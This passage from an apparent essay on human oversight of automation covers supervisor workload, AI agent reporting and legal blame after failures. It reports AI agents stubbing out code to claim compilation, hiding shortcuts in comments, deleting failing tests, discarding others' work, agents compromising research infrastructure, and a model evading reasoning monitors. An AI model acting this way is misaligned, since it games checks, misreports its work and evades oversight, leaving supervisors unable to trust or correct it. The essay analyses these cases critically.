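The Polish clinics came close to testing this remedy by accident. After the tool arrived, the doctors still performed about 47% of the examinations in the analysis without it, far more unaided practice than most supervisors could expect to get, yet their detection rate fell. If the tool caused the decline, unaided practice alone is not enough to maintain skill. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so she can practise for months without learning that she is getting worse. She would learn more if someone reviewed recordings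 of her examinations or ran the tool on them afterwards.

The kind of practice also matters. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-eye skills were somewhat rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next steps and recognising instrument failures. These pilots needed to practise thinking without the automation more than moving the controls. Briefly flying by hand in good weather would do little for that, and would not have prepared the crew of flight 447 for conflicting airspeed readings at night.

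Simulators let operators practice rare and dangerous situations, but only those that trainers have thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than only fixed responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

Supervisors also can't refresh a skill through practice if they never learned it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would never acquire them. A radiologist who trained before the scan tool arrived can refresh her skill at reading scans without it, but a trainee who has always had the tool must first learn that skill.

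### Too many systems for one person

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor can run out of time when she has several systems to look after. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed an upper limit on how many she can supervise. Suppose each system runs unattended for a time N and then needs her attention for a time I. While one system runs alone, she can attend to N/I others, one after another, so she can supervise at most N/I + 1 systems.

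If a driverless delivery vehicle runs for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the limit is 19/1 + 1 = 20 vehicles. The limit also equals 1 divided by the share of time each vehicle needs attention. Here that share is one minute in 20, or 5%.

The limit assumes that the vehicles take turns perfectly, but in reality they ask for help at irregular times, and two will often need it at once. The table shows the resulting delays if requests come at random, independently of each other, and the time needed for each varies randomly around the one-minute average (the times between requests and the times needed to handle them both follow exponential distributions).

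| Vehicles per supervisor | Share of her time spent helping | Average wait before she starts to help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 14 seconds |
| 10 | 48% | 41 seconds |
| 15 | 70% | 1 minute 31 seconds |
| 20 | 87% | 3 minutes 5 seconds |

At the theoretical limit, a vehicle waits on average three times as long as the help takes. The supervisor is still free 13% of the time, so a manager who looked only at workload might think the supervisor could take on more.

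Failures with a common cause are much worse. If a network fault stops all 20 vehicles at once and each needs one minute of help, the last waits 19 minutes. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said afterwards that its cars had sent a burst of requests for confirmation at dark junctions. The backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

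The value of I must also include the time the supervisor needs to understand the situation. If she needs a minute to work out what is happening before she can give a minute of help, I doubles and the limit falls from 20 vehicles to 10. The formula also covers only systems that ask for help. If she must find errors that the vehicles don't report, she has to keep checking vehicles that seem fine, and N becomes the longest time she can safely leave one unchecked.

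#### Staffing for driverless cars

Published staffing figures for driverless cars vary widely, partly because companies use people for different work. In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself while a person answers queries from its software or suggests a route, such as one around a parked lorry. In Germany, a technical supervisor does similar work when approving a manoeuvre. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance.

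In November 2023, Cruise, a driverless taxi company then owned by General Motors, disclosed that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars (CNBC, *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles*). By the formula, those shares give a limit of 25 to 50 cars per assistant, so Cruise was assigning each assistant fewer cars than that. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the company had deliberately overstaffed to handle local bursts of demand and expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car. That is plausible for unrelated requests, because a large pool of assistants evens them out, but much less plausible for requests caused by a city-wide power cut.

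The New York Times reported at about the same time that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle. The two figures are compatible because the newspaper's figure included other operations staff as well as the remote assistants on duty. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Some of those cars would have been parked or charging, so each assistant probably served fewer than 43 active cars.

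Remote driving does not allow such ratios. At Vay, a German company that delivers rental cars to customers, drivers steer the cars from a control station, and each moving car needs its own driver. The formula also gives a limit of one car per driver, because a car that cannot run unattended has an N of zero.

Delays also have different consequences in remote advice and remote driving. A car waiting for advice can usually stay where it is, although it may block an ambulance, but a car that loses its remote driver at 30 miles per hour must immediately stop itself. Waymo's ratio is not evidence that one person could safely drive or closely monitor 43 cars.

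#### Limits on workload

The obvious remedy is to limit how many systems each person supervises. Air traffic controllers already restrict how many aircraft may enter a sector. For driverless vehicles, though, the case for a particular limit rests mainly on calculations like these and on companies' experience. Most experiments on supervising several robots have used students and simulations, and the companies' staffing figures don't show how many problems their assistants missed.

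An operator could base the limit on the longest safe wait during its busiest hours. If a delivery vehicle can stand at a junction for only 40 seconds without causing danger, even ten vehicles per supervisor would be too many in the example above, because the average wait is 41 seconds and many waits will be longer. Sharing a fleet among several supervisors would shorten the waits. The limit can also be too low, because a supervisor with almost nothing to do is back to watching a quiet screen.

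No staffing level will help if a failure does its damage before anyone can understand it. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She argued that nobody should build the plant if engineers couldn't provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

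## How AI agents should report to the professionals who supervise them

A tool that reads scans gives a radiologist one answer per case, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions between an instruction and a result. A programmer who supervises an agent sees few of these actions, so she depends heavily on its reports. A good report gives her the information she needs for her next decision while she can still change the outcome.

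### One task from instruction to result

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to replace the code that calculates sales tax. The old code covers three countries, and the new code has to cover ten. The job would take her about a week, and the agent will work on it for several hours.

An agent should tell its supervisor its plan and assumptions before it changes anything. For example, an agent replacing some of a shop's code might plan to write the new code, run it beside the old code on last year's orders, and then switch over. It might assume that the shop's database stores prices without tax. A supervising programmer who knows that the German prices include tax can correct this in one sentence. If she discovered the mistake only at the end, she might have to discard most of the work. The agent should also say what it will count as finished, because passing the tests and matching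 the totals on last year's invoices are different standards.

An agent's request for permission should state the action, the reason for it, what could go wrong, whether it can be undone, and any safer alternative. For example, a programmer who sees only "Allow database access?" doesn't have enough information to decide whether the agent should read the live customer database. If the request also tells her that last month's backup would do almost as well, she can refuse without stopping the work.

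The agent should report any departure from its instructions when it happens. Suppose its supervisor told it not to add outside software, but it installed a package because it found no other source for the Swiss rounding rules. She may well accept this, but her team will have to maintain the package, so the decision is hers.

When an agent reports its test results, the professional supervising it needs to know which tests it ran, on which version of the code, which ones failed along the way, and whether it changed or skipped any. The number that passed is not enough, because an agent that deletes a failing test can truthfully report that every test passes. The later version of the IEEE definition of transparency would rule out such a report, since it includes a warning against true but misleading information.

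Finally, the agent should list what it did not check. For example, it should say that none of the 12,000 old orders it compared included a refund to a customer abroad. This may be the most valuable line in the report, because it shows the supervisor where to spend her hour of review.

#### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger task of this kind. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. The translation covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. Up to about 64 agents worked at once, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. The account is his own, and he works at Anthropic, which makes the model he used. Willison (2026) independently checked one of its claims, that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code already ran on the new version, and found evidence for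 it in his own copy.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate common patterns, and had it write up the results as a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. The trial gave him a chance to find bad assumptions while there was little work to redo.

Even so, the agents did not always do what he meant. When he asked them to get all the code to compile, some replaced the functions that would not compile with stubs, or empty stand-ins. A report that the code compiled would have been accurate but useless. Sumner also noticed suspiciously long comments justifying workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He writes that the problem stopped within a few hours.

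A disclosure can fail because it is in the wrong place. In one case, an agent set a size limit to 64 instead of the original 2,048 and noted in a code comment that the value was temporary. Nobody replaced it before merging the code into the main product, and real projects later ran into the lower limit. The comment was one line among a million. The agent should have put the shortcut in a list of unfinished work that Sumner would see before he accepted the result.

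Before merging, Sumner checked for himself that the tests were running. They all passed, but the port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. His team has since fixed them.

### What developers ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. It sets out the standards of a conscientious professional, including honesty about what they did and didn't do, how confident they are, and any mistakes they made. If Claude can't do a task as specified, Anthropic wants it to say so rather than bypass a safeguard or quietly deliver weaker work.

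The constitution also says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues with something else, or making choices that are easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the lost time just before a potentially destructive action.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has had similar rules since a September 2025 revision. An agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the side effects she will accept and when the agent should pause. It should also tell her about consequential actions, such as changing files or sending messages, especially those she would find hard to notice or undo.

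These rules match most of what the programmer needs, though neither company can guarantee that its models follow them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mentions that the company discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A supervisor should treat the documents as a description of the developer's aims.

#### Users who say they are experts

An agent usually can't check a user's claim to be a doctor or a database administrator. Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message in that setting and choosing the response that would work best across all of them. Claude may answer a question about maximum drug doses more freely when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that some people pose as doctors to get harmful information. A company that builds a product on Claude can also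 tell it to trust users' claims about their occupation. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to generally accept such claims, except when they are implausible and in some cases where accepting them could increase harm.

An agent can decide how far to rely on a user's claim of expertise by considering what would happen if the claim were false. Suppose a user says she is a database administrator. The agent can use technical terms and leave out the basics, because the worst result is that she has to ask what something means. If it also stops asking before it deletes records and the claim is false, the company could lose its data. Even a true claim would be a poor reason to stop asking, because she may have no authority over that database. Her employer knows who she is and what she may do, so it should set her permissions in the software instead of leaving the agent to judge them.

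An agent should also tell expert users when the evidence contradicts them. If an experienced programmer insists that stored prices exclude tax and the agent finds invoices that show otherwise, she needs to hear about the invoices as much as a beginner would.

### How professionals supervise agents now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) examines how people use the company's agents. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet it also reports that the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

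The two trends are consistent. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to step in when she sees a problem. Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving actions to monitoring the agent, which is closer to how a navigator supervises a ship.

The study can't show whether experienced users monitor well, because users may interrupt without having caught an error, and nobody counted the errors they missed. "Experienced" means experienced with Claude Code, so the group may include poor programmers who use it often. The figures are self-reported by a company that benefits if people trust its agents with more work.

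OpenAI reports that its own researchers, who are domain expert users, intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This figure is self-reported too, and an AI classifier judged the tasks' difficulty and outcomes, leaving out uncertain cases. OpenAI does not separate interventions that corrected a mistake from those where a researcher changed her mind. Still, if even successful tasks often need steering, an agent that reports only at the end gives its supervisor no good opportunity to steer.

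#### When the code outruns the reviewers

The best independent evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

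| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 afterwards. Applying the shares to these totals shows that human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39. They still could not keep up with the increase, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to roughly 99.

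Quality did not obviously drop at the company. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-authored changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little, or the automated reviewers were good at the job. But He and colleagues warn that these measures of quality miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The evidence also comes from only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

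The person reading an agent's report will be short of time. A reviewer with twice the workload needs to see first where the agent departed from its instructions and which parts have not been checked. A list of what the agent did well can come later.

### How often an agent should ask for approval

Frequent approval requests let the supervisor stop a harmful action before it happens. About two minutes into the main run of the Bun port, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes, including each other's. Sumner stopped the problem by forbidding those commands, but a request for approval would have given him a chance to refuse them beforehand.

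Frequent requests for approval use up attention on actions that don't need it. Suppose the tax task takes 400 actions, of which four could do serious damage or send the work in the wrong direction. If the programmer spends five seconds on each request, she uses about 33 minutes and gives the four important actions only five seconds each. If she reviewed only those four, she could spend more than eight minutes on each in the same time. After a hundred harmless requests, she will probably also approve the next one without reading it, which is another form of automation bias.

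One person cannot individually approve every change that a large number of agents make. In the busiest hour of the Bun port, the agents saved 695 sets of changes, which would have left a person about five seconds to approve each one. Every approval request also shortens the time an agent can run unattended, which lowers the number of agents one person can supervise.

Fewer reviews work only if they come at the right points, and an agent that misunderstands a task may also misjudge which of its actions are important. The employer or the programmer should therefore decide in advance which types of action need review. Good candidates are deleting data, spending money, sending anything outside the company, using live customer records, and changing or removing a test. The software that runs the agent should make it pause before these actions, so that the review doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.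 Sumner found that instructions alone didn't isolate his agents' tests well enough, and he used the operating system to limit their memory and processing power.

The programmer also needs to review the plan at the start and again after a small trial, since a wrong assumption can ruin the whole task even if no single action is dangerous. She can check a random sample of the rest of the work. Frequent approval still makes sense when she has never used the agent before or nobody has backed up the code.

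I think this arrangement is better than approving everything for most professional work, but the evidence is thin. None of the studies here compared the two methods by counting the errors that supervisors caught. The summary *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's study also favours making intervention easy over imposing rigid controls, but Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

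### Why an agent's account needs independent support

An agent's report comes from the same system as its work, so one misunderstanding can make both wrong. If the agent wrongly believes that Swiss tax applies to shipping, it will write code that charges the tax, write a test that checks for the tax, and report that the test passed. None of this is dishonest, but nothing in it would alert the programmer to the mistake. After several hours of work, an agent may also give a wrong account of what it did.

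If the software that carries out the agent's commands logs each command and its result, the programmer can check whether the agent really ran the tests it mentions. The agent should not be able to edit this log. However, the log doesn't show whether the tests were the right ones. To judge that, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, such as last year's invoices.

A second agent can review the work with some independence. In the Bun port, at least two agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that released memory while another part of the program was still using it. But the writers and reviewers were copies of the same model and probably shared some blind spots. Sumner writes that most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same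 in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, a necessary step ran in the version developers use for debugging, but Rust dropped it from the version users receive. Testing that version would have been a better check than another code review.

A reassuring report can also do harm by discouraging checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reviewers appear to have been language models playing people. About 30% of the drafts they reviewed contained an error. When reviewers were told the true rate, they always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Human reviewers may react less strongly, but an agent that writes "everything verified" at the top of its report also encourages them to skip checks.

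#### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and supervisors or monitoring software can read it. This text is often useful. If the agent writes that it can't make a test pass and will remove the test, the programmer knows what to look for.

The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence, and it may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, released in September 2026, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

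OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so the finding does not mean that the model usually hides things. OpenAI reported these results itself, although a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product. It still monitors the reasoning as one of several protections, and says that the field needs ways to check models that go beyond it. A supervisor can sensibly use the reasoning to find problems, and rely on logs and tests before concluding that there are none.

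### What machine-checked proofs settle

Mathematics offers the strongest independent check, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

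Everyone else has to rely on experts to read the remainder. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

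A developer's confidence is a poor substitute for either kind of check. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at the ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts' feedback supported at least five of the attempts, but one that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

When Lean accepts a complete proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and no expert needs to search for a sign error. Somebody must still check that the proof adds no assumptions, that no step is marked as skipped, and that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* attaches this last condition to its own use of Lean. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem. If the formal statement has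 "two odd numbers" by mistake, Lean will accept a proof, and the result will be correct but trivial.

Experts must also judge whether a result is new, whether it matters, and whether anyone can learn from it. Scientific American reports that the key step in an earlier result by Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's announcement did not seem to acknowledge. Experts may also be unable to build on a proof even if it is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the new paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

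Programmers seldom have a full proof that their code is correct, so they rely on tests, but a test, like a proof, only checks the code against the requirements someone gave it. Suppose an agent writes code that adds 19% tax to every item in a shop's German orders. The tests can pass even though Germany taxes books at 7%, if whoever wrote them didn't know about the lower rate. The programmer may not know either, so the agent should list the tax rates it used in plain words that she can send to the shop's accountant.

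## When a supervisor can fairly be held responsible

When a supervisor does not catch a failure and it causes harm, her duty, blame and legal liability are easy to confuse. A duty is something she must do, such as reading the scans that the tool marks as clear. She is to blame if she fails in that duty without a good excuse. Liability is a legal consequence, such as damages or a criminal sentence.

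A radiologist who faints at her desk fails to do her duty but is not to blame. If she skips a scan because she wants to go home, she is to blame even if the patient turns out to be healthy, although he would have little to sue for. A hospital usually has to pay for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. Similarly, the keeper of a driverless vehicle in Germany is liable without proof of fault.

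### Conditions for effective oversight and for blame

Whether it is fair to blame a supervisor depends largely on what she could have done. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a supervisor can reliably reduce risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

A supervisor has causal power if she can influence the system or its effects, whether by stopping it or disregarding its output. A broken stop button doesn't give her this power, and neither does a right to object if her office ignores objections.

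A supervisor has epistemic access if they know enough to recognise the danger and choose an action that would avert it, even if they are unsure about much else.

A supervisor has self-control if she can decide on any action open to her and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away. According to Sterz and colleagues, a job can also take it away if it is so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander.

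A supervisor has fitting intentions when she wants to do the job properly. A racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly has power, knowledge and self-control, but he makes the outcome worse. Intentions can also conflict without malice, as when a company asks a hiring manager both to pick the strongest candidates and to correct unfairness in the ranking. Faas and colleagues point out that a supervisor's motivation depends partly on how her job is designed, so her employer shares responsibility for it.

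Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A supervisor who lacks any of these will be ineffective, but she also has an excuse. Bad intentions would make her ineffective too, but would not excuse her.

A radiologist who met every condition can be responsible in this sense without being to blame, because she may have weighed the evidence sensibly and still been wrong. A missing condition excuses her only if she didn't cause it herself. A driver who falls asleep can't steer, but people rightly blame him for setting out exhausted, so the test has to cover his earlier choices as well as the moment of the crash. Sterz and colleagues caution that definitions of responsibility vary between areas of law and legal systems, so one can't predict a verdict from their conditions.

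### The Uber crash in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how hard these conditions can be to apply. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit her in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence of events.

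| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
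| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was about 12 feet from Herzberg when the alert sounded, and it hit her at 39 mph. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

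Uber restricted the system's braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited one second. It then braked as hard as Uber allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, leaving the operator to handle the emergency.

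Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Phone and streaming records show that she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been looking at the car's tablet, but its log shows no interaction just before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time.

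Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash, assuming ideal sensors. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

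About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. A camera in each car faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Their checks in the year before the crash caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board does not assign fault, however, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

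#### The legal outcome

The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision about charges to another county. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and returned the case. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office did not explain its reasons, so the decision is weak evidence of how much moral blame the company deserves. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019).

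Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because the case ended in a plea agreement, no jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

#### Which conditions held

Vasquez had causal power for most of the approach, since braking or steering would have given her control at once. She also had most of the knowledge the job required. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's training included motorised dummies as stand-ins for pedestrians. She didn't know that Herzberg was in the road, but only because she was looking elsewhere. She may not have known that the system would hold back its brakes without alerting her. If she expected it to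 brake hard for a pedestrian, her inattention is easier to understand, but she still had instructions to intervene herself.

Self-control is the condition most open to dispute. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and experiments on attention suggest that most people would watch less closely after dozens of uneventful trips. But the board also called an earlier 26.5-second glance deliberate. She took a phone out of her backpack about 15 minutes before the drive, and the show was already playing when she reached a public road, so boredom on that trip can't fully explain her distraction. Her intentions did not fit the job that night, although Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

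Vasquez therefore deserves blame for not watching the road. But Uber largely meets the same conditions. It controlled the brakes, the alerts and the staffing. It also trained operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and had already dismissed nine operators for using phones. Sterz and colleagues allow more than one party to be responsible for the same risk, so her fault does not reduce Uber's.

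### Whether oversight rules put blame in the wrong place

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses this as a metaphor for a person who had little control over what a system did but takes the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and its makers. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, where much of the blame fell on the operators' mistakes even though the design of the equipment had helped cause those mistakes.

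The Tempe crash fits this idea only partly, since a person can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. Vasquez had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were relying on a misleading light. But prosecutors did not charge anyone else, including the managers who had made her the last safeguard.

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that oversight rules can lead to supervisors being blamed for a system's mistakes. He examined 41 policies and found little evidence that people can do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that requiring oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable. For example, a welfare agency might buy a program that often wrongly flags claimants for fraud. When critics complain, the agency can answer that an official reviews every flag. The program then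 stays in use, and the official is held responsible for its mistakes. Before the agency could use the program, Green would require it to show that the program is suitable and that officials can catch its errors. The decision would then go to public review.

This is a good argument against relying on untested oversight, but not for removing supervisors, because some do prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a recommendation required a manager's approval. They had other information about the family and were able to act on it.

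A system's flaws also don't excuse a professional who ignores a clear duty that she could easily have carried out, such as putting her phone away. Green's objection is much stronger when supervisors try to supervise but can't, as with recruiters who see one application at a time and have no way to notice a pattern of discrimination.

### How the public and the courts divide blame

When a person and a machine both make mistakes, people seem inclined to blame the person. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants about crashes in cars where a human and software shared control. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both did, participants blamed the machine less. This pattern could have worked against Vasquez at a trial.

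Whether people hold a clinician liable for missing something depends partly on whether the AI system caught it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked US adults to imagine being jurors in a suit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, 50% when an AI tool had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the tool had found it. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when they were told how many of the tool's positive findings were false.

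These participants read short summaries, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Still, the result suggests a problem for supervisors who override carefully. A radiologist who dismisses many false alarms will occasionally dismiss a real one, and the jury will hear mainly about that one. If she expects the jury to blame her, she has a reason to act on every flag. Sterz and colleagues similarly warn that a supervisor who has to write a report after each override may leave wrong outputs uncorrected. Jurors should therefore hear about the tool's error rates as well as the missed bleed.

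In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Florida found in August 2025 that a driver was 67% responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33%. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had reached for a dropped phone when his car ran through a junction and hit two people beside a parked vehicle, killing one of them. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver was a lay person in his own car. A jury might expect more of a trained operator, but also more of the employer who trained her.

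When lawyers have cited judgments that don't exist, courts have put most of the blame on the lawyers. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on two such cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, and held that lawyers who use AI for research have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred lawyers to their regulators. It also told the leaders of the profession to take practical measures, so it treated checking as partly their responsibility.

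In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama made a similar distinction between professional and employer in *Johnson v. Dunn*. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers over citations that ChatGPT had invented and removed them from the case. She did not sanction their firm, because it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct.

The lawyers had power, knowledge and self-control. Looking up a case takes a few minutes and gives a definite answer. A radiologist judging a faint shadow has no such check, so it would be unfair to hold her to the lawyers' standard for every wrong diagnosis.

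A provider may also be held responsible for decisions that its customers make with its product. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose hiring software he says unlawfully screened him out. In 2024, a federal court in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court allowed his age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated.

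### Dividing responsibility by knowledge and control

A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask, for each failure, who knew or should have known about it and who could have changed it. The table does this for the Tempe crash, where Uber both developed and used the system.

| Failure | Who knew or should have known | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was not watching the road | The operator; Uber, which had caught others using phones | The operator, by putting the phone away; Uber, by reviewing recordings or keeping a second operator |
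| The system held back its brakes without an alert | Uber | Uber |
| The system lost track of Herzberg's movement | Uber, through testing | Uber |
| Volvo's automatic braking was off | Uber and Volvo | Uber, with Volvo's help |

The last safeguard was possible, because the two companies solved the interference between their radars after the crash. On this analysis, Vasquez is responsible for one failure and Uber for all four, although her failure alone was enough to remove the last chance of preventing the death.

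Moral blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. If two people could each have prevented a death and both carelessly failed to, both may be fully to blame. A court that divides damages needs shares that add up to 100%, as the jury's did in Florida, but a driver's 67% share doesn't mean he was only two-thirds morally to blame.

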